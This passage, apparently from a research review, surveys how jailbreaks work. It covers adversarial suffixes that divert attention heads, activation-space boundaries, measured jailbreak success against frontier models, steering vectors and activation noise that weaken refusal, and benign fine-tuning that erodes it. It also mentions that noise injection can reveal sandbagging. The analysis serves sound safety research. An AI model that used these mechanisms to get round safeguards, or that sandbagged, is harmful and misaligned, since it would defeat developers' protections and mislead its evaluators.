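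*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this account to hypothesise that attacks a model resists one at a time can work in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety tuning. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood. That seems fair, because Wei and colleagues could not look inside the closed models they tested, and their strongest attacks exploited both causes at once. Mismatched generalisation is also hard to disprove, because once a prompt has succeeded, it is easy to say that it must have been outside what safety tuning covered.

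### What an optimised suffix does

An optimised suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. A search program finds it by trying many changes and keeping those that make the model less likely to refuse. The string is usually meaningless to a human reader.

Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each in three versions: unchanged, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how strongly the activations at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. The unchanged requests scored high, but with the optimised suffix the score fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests. Requests with random suffixes still scored high, so adding gibberish was not enough to explain the drop.

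Arditi and colleagues studied how an optimised adversarial suffix suppresses refusal by looking at the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. They measured each head's direct contribution to the refusal direction r̂ as the dot product of r̂ and the head's output, then picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend mainly to the request. When the suffix was added, they attended more to the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

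An attention head divides a total attention of 1 among the preceding tokens, so a suffix that draws attention can leave less for the harmful request. To use invented numbers, suppose the request's tokens supply 10 units along the refusal direction and the suffix supplies none. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the request contributes 8 units. If the suffix reduces that share to 0.2, the head contributes 2 units, and much less of the request's effect reaches the point where the reply begins, even though the harmful words are all still in the prompt.

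Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study, which found that suffixes left a model's representation of *harmfulness* largely unchanged. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhao and colleagues later found evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. The position of the suffix also fits this explanation. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the words of the request, only what later tokens take from them. Arditi and colleagues say that studying a single suffix on a single model does not give a full explanation, and other suffixes may work differently.

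### A boundary in activation space

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, compared many more prompts, again on a single model. They ran 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreak prompts through Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model with no dedicated safety tuning, and recorded the activations at the last token. The jailbreaks came from seven methods, including optimised suffixes, prompts refined by another model, and requests disguised as pictures made of text. One method supplied 1,872 of the jailbreaks and another supplied 110.

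In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, ordinary harmful prompts formed a cluster, and most jailbreak prompts lay outside it. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary. To measure the separation, they drew a ball at each layer around the centre of the harmful activations, just large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside. The shift away from the harmful cluster began in the lowest layers and was largest in the low and middle ones.

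They then tested whether distance alone could defeat refusal by pushing the activations of harmful prompts in random directions:

a becomes a + d û

Here a is the activation, û is a random direction of length one, and d is the distance. With no push, the model refused more than 99% of the time. Refusals became rarer as d grew, and most of the drop came within a fairly narrow range, which the researchers take as the position of the boundary. But they counted refusals by keyword matching, so part of the drop may come from garbled text that was counted as non-refusal. The boundary, if there is one, also isn't clean. In one example, the model refused at a distance of 5, started to comply at 30, refused again at 80, and began a slide presentation on the forbidden topic at 100.

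Pushing jailbreak activations back into the harmful region gives better evidence of cause and effect, though the results are mixed. After Gao and colleagues limited extreme values in a few layers, all the jailbreak activations fell inside that region. On a test of 50 harmful requests, refusals rose from 4% to 100% for one type of optimised suffix, but only from 6% to 44% for a method that evolves readable prompts. Being inside the region evidently makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. The study also has no control like Arditi and colleagues' random suffixes. It did not include harmless requests in the same strange formats, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift in activations comes from the strangeness of the text.

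Both studies found that a successful jailbreak changes the activations just before the reply so that they no longer resemble those of an ordinary harmful request. They seem to disagree about where the activations end up. Arditi and colleagues found that the activations of jailbroken requests resembled those of harmless requests along one direction, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the activations mostly occupied regions of their own.

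Both can be true, because a request can look harmless along the refusal direction and still be far from both groups. In the two-number example from the previous section, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the harmful and harmless averages were (4, 6) and (1, 2). Their components along the refusal direction are 7.2 and 2.2. Suppose a jailbreak moves a harmful request to (9, −4). Its component is 0.6 × 9 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.2, the same as the harmless average's, so a test along the refusal direction would classify it as harmless. But it is 10 units from the harmless average and about 11 from the harmful one, although those two averages are only 5 apart.

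Researchers still disagree about whether a straight line or flat surface can separate harmful from harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues say that in most layers it cannot, and that earlier studies found otherwise because they used only about 100 prompts of each type. In the lowest layer, harmful and harmless prompts separated clearly with 100 of each but overlapped with 5,000 of each. However, Gao and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional plots of activations with 4,096 entries, and groups that overlap in two dimensions can be separate in the full space. Their result is a good reason to distrust clear separation in plots of small samples, but it doesn't rule out a single refusal direction.

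### How leading models hold up

Vicuna and the small Qwen model are much easier to attack than the systems most people now use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for every system they examined. But breaking the systems had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse with an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to find the new attack needed for a model released six months later.

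That improvement covers only some models and some subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not fix the problem. According to the institute, robustness depended most on how much work the developer had put into defences, which include external classifiers as well as safety tuning.

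Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports an experiment in which four reasoning models tried to persuade nine other models to comply with 70 harmful requests. For 68 of the requests, at least one pairing produced an answer with the highest harm score, although the most resistant target gave such answers to only two. This differs from self-jailbreaking, which involves no second model.

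*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for 2026, covering three Anthropic models. An open-weight model that does not refuse requests wrote the attacks for 7,826 harmful requests. It used one method that rewrote a request persuasively, once, without seeing any reply, and another that searched through many versions, using the target's replies as a guide. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

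| Model | Search guided by replies | Single persuasive rewrite | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Attacks succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. But Franco tested it in a later round with a newer attacking model, so the increase since Fable 5 may partly reflect better attacks. Search succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, largely because Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that the models answered, search succeeded at similar rates: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

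The absolute rates depend heavily on the judges. One of the five rated only 20% of the disputed responses harmful, while the others ranged from 58% to 67%, so a response usually counted as a success only if all four of the others judged it harmful. Most successful searches worked within the first two rounds of rewriting. If every try had the same independent chance of success, later rounds would have produced more successes, so some requests are probably much easier to get answered than others.

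Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play, now almost never work on the two models Franco tested them on. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) against Fable 5. In 2023, Claude v1.3 answered 38% of Wei and colleagues' encoded requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Anthropic appears to have closed the simplest gaps in what safety tuning covers, but attacks that adapt to the model's replies still succeed fairly often.

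In its 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, a published safety assessment, Anthropic says that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and that it has set its classifiers cautiously enough to block some harmless uses. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 8% success rate, because Franco's list runs from malware to legal advice and the imitation of someone's style, and many successes on it would presumably not count as critical. Anthropic had already disagreed with a hacker about what counts as a jailbreak in June 2026. Shortly after Fable 5's release, the hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

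## Random noise and steering vectors in a model's activations

Anyone running an open-weight model can change its activations directly, without searching for an adversarial prompt, and the change can weaken refusal even if it wasn't designed to. In several studies, researchers added random noise to the activations, or steering vectors meant for something harmless such as tidier output. The models then answered some harmful requests they had previously refused. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the strength of the disturbance, and researchers have not settled why it happens.

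### Fresh noise and fixed vectors

Noise injection adds new random numbers to the residual stream at every token:

x becomes x + ε

Here x is the activation for one token, and ε is a vector whose entries come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. Activation steering adds the same vector at every token:

x becomes x + αv

The vector v has length one, and α sets the steering strength. Usually v represents something the user wants more of, such as formal language, but it can also be a random direction that is chosen once and then kept fixed.

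Fresh noise and a fixed vector have different effects because attention combines information from many tokens. Suppose each of 100 tokens receives a disturbance of length 75, and an attention head averages over all of them. Fresh noise points a different way at each token and mostly cancels out, so the average has a length of about 75/√100 = 7.5. A fixed vector, even a random one, points the same way at every token, so the average still has length 75. Some papers call both "noise", which makes their results look more comparable than they are.

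### What fresh noise does to refusals

Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. Deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection, and the models' chain-of-thought reasoning stayed largely intact. It is unclear from the abstract whether 27% is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. If the starting rate were 10%, it would rise to 37% in the first case and 12.7% in the second.

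Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Aligned but Fragile* and reported full figures. They added noise of several strengths to Llama 3 8B's activations and had three judges score its answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. They also measured the model's average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

| Noise in Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Attack success, HarmBench judge | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 | Attack success, keyword matching |
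|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Second | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Third | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

At the second noise level, harmful answers had roughly doubled by every judge's count, and the model had lost about seven points of accuracy. The noise therefore harmed safety more than ability, but it clearly harmed both. This result is less striking than the other study's finding that reasoning stayed largely intact, though the two studies used different tests and probably different amounts of noise.

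The judges disagree more as the noise gets stronger. At the strongest level, Llama Guard and keyword matching count more than half of the responses as harmful, while the HarmBench judge counts fewer than at the previous level. The likely reason is garbled text, which is neither a refusal nor useful. The same paper's tests of quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers so that it needs less memory, support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B to four bits, the model lost more than half of its accuracy and could barely predict ordinary text. Keyword matching gave this model an attack success rate of 100%, Llama Guard gave it 72%, and the HarmBench judge gave it zero. Showing that noise makes a model harmful therefore requires a judge that can recognise nonsense.

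Activation noise weakened Qwen2-7B's safety tuning much less than Llama's. Noise that lowered Qwen's accuracy by about five points raised its rate of harmful answers by less than two points, according to every judge. Noise that lowered its accuracy by 11 points raised that rate by four to nine points, whereas Llama's rate rose by 15 to 29 points for a similar loss of accuracy. Part of the difference may be that Qwen had less safety to lose, since it gave harmful answers to about 30% of the requests even without noise.

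### One random vector

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested fixed vectors instead. Their models refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench when left alone. Steering in a random direction raised the rate of harmful compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. (The first version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.)

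The first test used one request, on bomb-making, and 1,000 random vectors at a range of strengths, set relative to the usual length of the model's activations. Falcon3-7B complied under at most 3% of the vectors. Its rate fell again with stronger steering because the output turned into nonsense, which the judge always counted as safe. Llama 3.1 8B needed much stronger steering and reached 18% at the highest strength. That is outside the paper's headline range, and steering this strong also does real damage to the model's other abilities.

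Korznikov and colleagues chose a moderate steering strength for each model, at which the model still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's score fell by less than 1%. They then tried 1,000 random vectors on each request in the full set of 100. On average, Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Llama's average rate by topic ranged from 13% for fraud and deception to 0.1% for economic harm and for sexual content.

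These rates are low but probably real. The judge model here treated incoherent and repetitive text as safe, unlike the keyword count that Gao and colleagues used. People checked 100 Llama responses that the judge had marked harmful and agreed with 94 of those labels. They did not check responses marked safe, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

The layer where the vector is added also matters. Llama was most vulnerable in its middle layers and fairly vulnerable in its early ones, and compliance dropped sharply when the researchers steered late layers. They think this suggests that steering disrupts refusal while the model is still forming it. A simpler possibility is that a disturbance added late passes through fewer layers and has less chance to grow. Both explanations are compatible with the earlier evidence that late layers express refusal, because those experiments used vectors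 computed to affect refusal, which can work where random vectors can't.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Developers use such features to control a model in a way they can interpret. On the bomb-making request, the features raised compliance by one to four percentage points more than random vectors did. On the full set, compliance was 4.6% with both, but the comparison is uneven because the features were applied at a later layer, where steering should have less effect.

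The paper stresses that 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one request, but with 100 requests even a low success rate produces many such features. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance on every request, the share with at least one success would be 1 − 0.954^100, or about 99%. The actual share was lower, and the most effective feature broke 35 requests, which would almost never happen by chance at that rate. Some features are therefore much more dangerous than others.

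It is still hard to predict which features will make a model comply with harmful requests when used for steering. The most effective ones represented concepts such as modal verbs, lists of options and brand identity, and a feature that worked on a request in one category was seldom much more likely than average to work on one in another. A developer who screened features on a few harmful requests would miss many of the risky ones. Korznikov and colleagues tried the brand identity feature on a public service that lets customers steer Llama. With the steering strength left at its default, they got harmful answers to several requests. Some answers began with a disclaimer, and others presented the harmful content as fiction. The researchers had picked the feature because it worked well in their own tests, so this shows only that such a failure can happen in a real product.

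### Why random vectors probably don't cancel the refusal direction

A random vector might have the same effect as directional ablation if it happened to point against the refusal direction. This is very unlikely, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is usually almost perpendicular to any given direction.

Take a random vector of length one in a space of d dimensions. Its components along d perpendicular directions, squared and added up, must come to 1. The vector favours no direction, so each squared component is 1/d on average, and the typical component along any fixed direction is about

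1/√d

Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so a random vector of length 75 has a component along the refusal direction with a typical size of 75/√4096, or about 1.2. This component is as likely to be positive, which would strengthen refusal, as negative. Only about one vector in 740 would have a component of −3.5 or lower.

Suppose that a harmful request scores 15 units higher along the refusal direction than a harmless one (an invented figure). A vector pointing in the opposite direction can close the gap with a length of 15. A random vector of length 75, five times longer, typically moves the score by only 1.2. Even if refusal used five perpendicular directions, as in the largest cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, the random vector's component in the space spanned by those directions would typically be only about 2.6 units long.

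The measurements in *The Rogue Scalpel* support the same conclusion, although they cover features and not random vectors. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. The cosine between two unrelated directions in a space this size typically differs from zero by about 0.016, so the overlap is close to what chance would produce. The seven features listed individually had cosines from −0.022 to 0.024, and some pointed slightly towards refusal.

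More than 80% of the features broke refusal on at least one request. That is more than we would expect if cancelling the refusal direction were the only way to break refusal, because then only vectors pointing against it could work, and only about half of the directions unrelated to refusal do.

The calculation applies only to the layer where the vector is added. The small cosines rule out a direct push along the refusal direction at that layer, but later layers process the changed activation in complicated ways and could still shift it along that direction.

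A long random vector could also weaken refusal whatever its direction. Llama rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If the activation has length 100 and the added vector has length 75, the two are almost at right angles, so their sum has length of about √(100² + 75²) = 125. After rescaling, every part of the original activation, including the part that promotes refusal, has 100/125, or 80%, of its former strength. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it can't be the full one, because it would make all random vectors of the same length about equally dangerous.

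### Steering for harmless purposes

Most people who steer a model want to improve it, and three audits from 2026 examined how their steering vectors affect safety. With these vectors, unlike random ones, the effect on safety depends partly on how much the vector overlaps with the model's refusal direction.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, considered a developer who applies a steering vector to a model before offering it to the public. The attacker has access only to the finished service, not to the vector. They built one vector to make models more compliant with ordinary requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both had the intended effect. For example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, and the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B.

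The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench with no jailbreak wording. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising because the vector, though derived entirely from harmless instructions, was a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from zero to 11.5%, which is more informative because formatting has no obvious connection to safety.

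Steering also helped an automated attack that rewrites requests until one works. Against Llama 2 7B, the attack's success rate rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. Xiong and colleagues report the same pattern for two other attacks, but on only 50 requests. One of those increases, from 10% to 14%, is a difference of two requests.

A steering vector's effect on safety is hard to predict from the trait it targets. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposition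 to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse more harmless questions. Steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points when prompts had no jailbreak wording. With two simple jailbreaks taken from Wei and colleagues, the largest changes were a 57-point rise and a 50-point fall.

In five of the six models, vectors pointing against the refusal direction raised attack success and those pointing towards it lowered it, with correlations between cosine and attack success of −0.92 to −0.95. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, the correlation was 0.15. Each correlation seems, from the reported statistics, to be based on only about nine vectors, but five correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance.

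Li and colleagues next tested whether the overlap causes the effect. They used directional ablation to remove the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. This shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models, whereas it should have eliminated the change if the overlap were the whole cause. For Qwen 14B under one of the jailbreaks, the change went from 20.6 points to 17.4. So the cosine with refusal predicts most of the variation between vectors, but removing the overlap undoes only a small part of the effect. The overlap may partly be a marker for something else that these vectors share. Li and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: the ablation misses further refusal directions, and later layers rebuild the part it removed.

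This can be reconciled with the results for random vectors. A steering vector of length 75 with a cosine of −0.2 would have a component of −15 along the refusal direction, about 13 times the size of a random vector's typical component. Vectors built from traits like sycophancy can therefore weaken refusal partly by directly opposing the refusal direction, while random vectors must weaken it in some other way. The vectors whose overlap with that direction Li and colleagues had removed may have worked in that other way too.

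Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive, but their figures only partly support this. The relationship between cosine and attack success gets steeper from Qwen 3B to Qwen 32B, but under the jailbreak where it was clearest, the average change in attack success peaked at 14B and fell at 32B.

Ordinary safety tests can miss the damage done by steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to stop models from refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The methods worked, and the models kept their fluency and general abilities and still largely refused plainly harmful requests. But jailbreaks became substantially more effective against them, even with steering designed to preserve proper refusals. One of the methods makes the steering vector perpendicular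 to the direction for such refusals, much like the subtraction that Li and colleagues tried.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar effect when they steered models to rely more on documents supplied with a question. The models used relevant documents better and could still answer without any, but they were more likely to make mistakes when the documents were misleading. Steering may therefore weaken resistance to hostile inputs in general, not only when it targets refusal.

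### First tokens, margins and curvature

Since the refusal direction can't account for everything, researchers have proposed other explanations, which are not mutually exclusive.

Building on the idea of shallow alignment, Xiong and colleagues think that steering mainly shifts the first few tokens of the reply. To test this, they took 125 harmful answers written by a different model and compared the probabilities that the original and steered models gave to each next token. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, and the difference then shrank quickly.

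That fits the theory, but almost any successful jailbreak would produce the same pattern. The answers had compliant openings, so after a few words both models were continuing a text that had already begun to comply. The measurement shows when the difference appears, but not what causes it. The harmful answers that Korznikov and colleagues got by steering fit the theory a little better, since several opened with a note or disclaimer where a refusal would normally go. If "deeper" safety tuning in the study by Shahani and colleagues means tuning that reaches beyond the opening, its failure to help against noise counts against the theory, at least as a complete explanation.

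A second idea is that steering shrinks a safety margin. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score, w·x, is above 10, and a harmful request scores 16. If a steering vector and a jailbreak each lower the score by 4, either one alone leaves it at 12, and the model still refuses. Together they lower it to 8, and the model complies. This would explain why a steered model can pass an ordinary safety test and still be much easier to jailbreak, as Goyal and Daumé found, and why the vectors in the study by Li and colleagues had larger effects when combined with a jailbreak.

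The direct evidence for a smaller margin is weaker. Xiong and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, drew a line between harmful and harmless requests, and counted how many harmful ones crossed it after steering. About 61% crossed with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. As with Gao and colleagues' plots, a line drawn in two dimensions needn't match any boundary the model uses. The two percentages are also almost equal, although the compliance vector reduced safety far more.

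A simple margin can't explain the effect of random vectors either. Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), which is tiny for a random v for the same reason as before. This could change the outcome only for requests that were already very close to the threshold. The vectors that worked would then all break the same easy requests first and differ only in how many harder ones they broke. Korznikov and colleagues found some evidence of this, since features that broke requests in hard categories were slightly more likely to break easier ones, but different vectors mostly broke different requests.

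The third explanation is about curvature. Safety tuning adjusts a model's weights θ until its loss f (its error on safety examples) is low. If the weights sit at the bottom of a narrow valley, a small random step in almost any direction leads uphill. For a random step v, with one Gaussian entry per weight, and a small scale ρ, the average increase is approximately

average of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ) ≈ (ρ²/2) × (the sum of the curvatures in all directions)

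The slope doesn't appear because steps in opposite directions cancel it out, leaving only the curvature. A model has billions of weights, so many slight curvatures can add up to a large total. The idea is attractive for random disturbances because it works even for directions unrelated to refusal. The same reasoning applies to activations, with x in place of θ.

Liu and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe a "sharp or overfitted safety boundary", but they didn't measure the curvature. They gave Llama a short extra round of training based on its loss at randomly shifted weights, which should favour a flatter minimum. Under fairly strong activation noise, harmful answers then fell from 21.1% to 19.9%, according to the HarmBench judge. A change of about one percentage point is compatible with the curvature account but is weak evidence for it.

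### When the noise is in the weights

Refusal can survive small random changes to a model's weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) found that safety in popular open-weight models stayed at its original level until the changes reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. The researchers call the range in which safety holds a safety basin. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually as the changes grew.

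This contradicts any claim that a model's refusals fall apart at the slightest disturbance, and it sits awkwardly with the narrow valley of the curvature account. Yet it doesn't contradict the activation studies, because "small" means different things in the two places. Random weight changes E turn a layer's output from Wx into

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

The extra term Ex disturbs the activations, but it depends on x, so it is neither fresh noise nor a fixed vector. Its size depends on E, which makes it hard to match to the noise levels in an activation study. Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors with a substantial fraction of the activations' length, and weight changes with an effect that large might well lie outside the basin.

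One way around this is to compare disturbances by how much they reduce a model's ability. Liu and colleagues tested both weight noise and activation noise on Llama 3 8B. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by 2.9 points raised harmful answers by three to four points, depending on the judge. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by nearly eight points raised harmful answers by 6 to 15 points, similar to the effect of activation noise that lowered accuracy by a comparable amount. In Qwen2-7B, the weaker weight noise made almost no difference to safety. These results roughly fit the idea that each model has a basin and Llama's is narrower, although three noise levels are too few to show whether safety falls sharply at the basin's edge.

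Rounding Llama's weights harmed its safety more than random noise that reduced accuracy by a similar amount. When Liu and colleagues rounded only the weights to four bits, the model lost 2.5 points of accuracy, but harmful answers rose by about 10 points according to all three judges. The same rounding didn't make Qwen2-7B any less safe. People routinely round the weights of open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so rounding is a more realistic disturbance than Gaussian noise. The Llama result also suggests that a basin mapped with random changes may not predict how a model responds to non-random ones.

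Adding noise to a model's weights can help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Noise normally lowers a model's scores, but Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that it could raise the scores of sandbagging models, because it disturbed the underperformance more than the underlying ability. An evaluator can therefore add noise to a suspect model and treat an improvement as a warning sign.

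Refusal resembles sandbagging in that training or instructions suppress something the model can do, and noise sometimes restores it. But suppression is not always easier to disrupt than ability. Within the safety basin, small weight changes start to reduce the model's ability while safety stays level. Refusal may take a larger disturbance to shift because developers train it on far more examples than a typical sandbagging experiment uses.

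## How further training wears refusal away

Small random changes to a model's weights often leave refusal intact. Fine-tuning changes the weights in particular directions over many steps, and it can weaken refusal even when none of the training examples is related to harm. For example, a chat model fine-tuned on customer emails may start answering questions about explosives that it used to refuse.

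### Why an unrelated task matters

Fine-tuning makes a set of example answers more likely. It does this by lowering a loss:

task loss = −(average of log p(answer | request))

If no example contains a refusal, this loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacks the penalty in InstructGPT's objective for drifting from the earlier model.

This explains why refusal has no protection, but not why training on emails should damage it. Suppose a second loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest. A training step of size η moves the weights against the task gradient, which changes the refusal loss by about

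−η × (task gradient · refusal gradient)

A model with two weights might have a refusal gradient of (3, 4) and a learning rate η of 0.01. If the task gradient is (4, −3), its dot product with the refusal gradient is zero, so the step doesn't change the refusal loss. If the task gradient is (2, −4), the dot product is 6 − 16 = −10, so the refusal loss rises by 0.1. In a model with billions of weights, the gradients of unrelated tasks should be almost perpendicular, as random vectors are, so fine-tuning should be nearly harmless.

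In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this reassurance holds only at the start. The task gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the task loss can bend the path towards the few weight directions that refusal depends on. Under their conditions, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t. The damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. If it grew exactly as t⁴, only a sixteenth of the final damage would have appeared halfway through a run.

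The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable, but the proof covers only early training and assumes that the curvature bends the path this way. The experiments tested other parts of the theory, using seven datasets and two small models. One score measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions, and it mostly separated damaging datasets from mild ones. But two of the damaging datasets it identified had harmful content, one bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. The score didn't clearly identify the one damaging dataset made of ordinary instructions. It also failed to track harm under low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

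### The first demonstrations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' responses to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses that scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage. Training on a small set of openly harmful examples did far more, raising the share to 92% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for Llama.

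Training on harmless data weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggested that safety tuning may have covered these subjects less well. They proposed two causes for the overall weakening. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. The second is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since training only on helpful answers would push the model towards helpfulness.

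He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that some harmless training examples weaken refusal more than others. They ranked harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones, measured either in the model's activations or in their effect on its weights. Llama 2 7B answered none of 520 harmful requests before this training, 13% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 71% after training on the 100 top-ranked examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples had a slightly smaller effect (66%).

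Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic. Random lists from Alpaca raised the attack success rate to 39%, and random maths questions to 56%. When He and colleagues rewrote the 100 random answers as lists, the rate rose from 13% to 55.5%. The rewriting barely changed the content, so format must matter a good deal. They guessed that such examples train the model to open with something like "1." where a refusal would open with "I'm sorry". This fits the idea that safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens.

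### Which harmless data does most damage

Later studies have confirmed the erosion for more tasks and kinds of model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often on Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on maths, sentiment classification or code. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same erosion in models that take audio input, though its extent depended on the design of the audio encoder. Training a model to reason can also weaken refusal, but in that case the chain of thought also contributes.

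It is less clear why some harmless datasets do more damage than others. One possibility is that the data is new to the model. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This did far less damage than training on the original human-written or machine-written answers, and with Dolly the model became slightly safer at first. The damage therefore depends on something about the new content or format, and not just on the act of training. However, a model already finds its own answers likely, so training on them probably changes the weights very little. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new data from the effect of larger weight changes.

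*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* attributes the loss of refusal to similarity, both between the safety examples and the later training data and within the later data itself. The researchers trained several chat models from the same pretrained Llama 2, using safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data of a later task. After that task, the models with dissimilar safety examples were up to 10.33 points less harmful. The paper also reports that training on 100 examples that closely resemble one another does more damage than training on 100 chosen for their resemblance to harmful data (56% against 41% with Alpaca). It concludes that narrow data causes the damage, whether or not the data consists of lists. But the narrow Alpaca set did consist of lists, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of lists.

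Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training. They first found a harmful direction v in weight space by training a copy of the model on unsafe answers. Then, at each step t of harmless training, they measured how far the weights θ had moved along it:

drift = (θ at step t − θ at the start) · v

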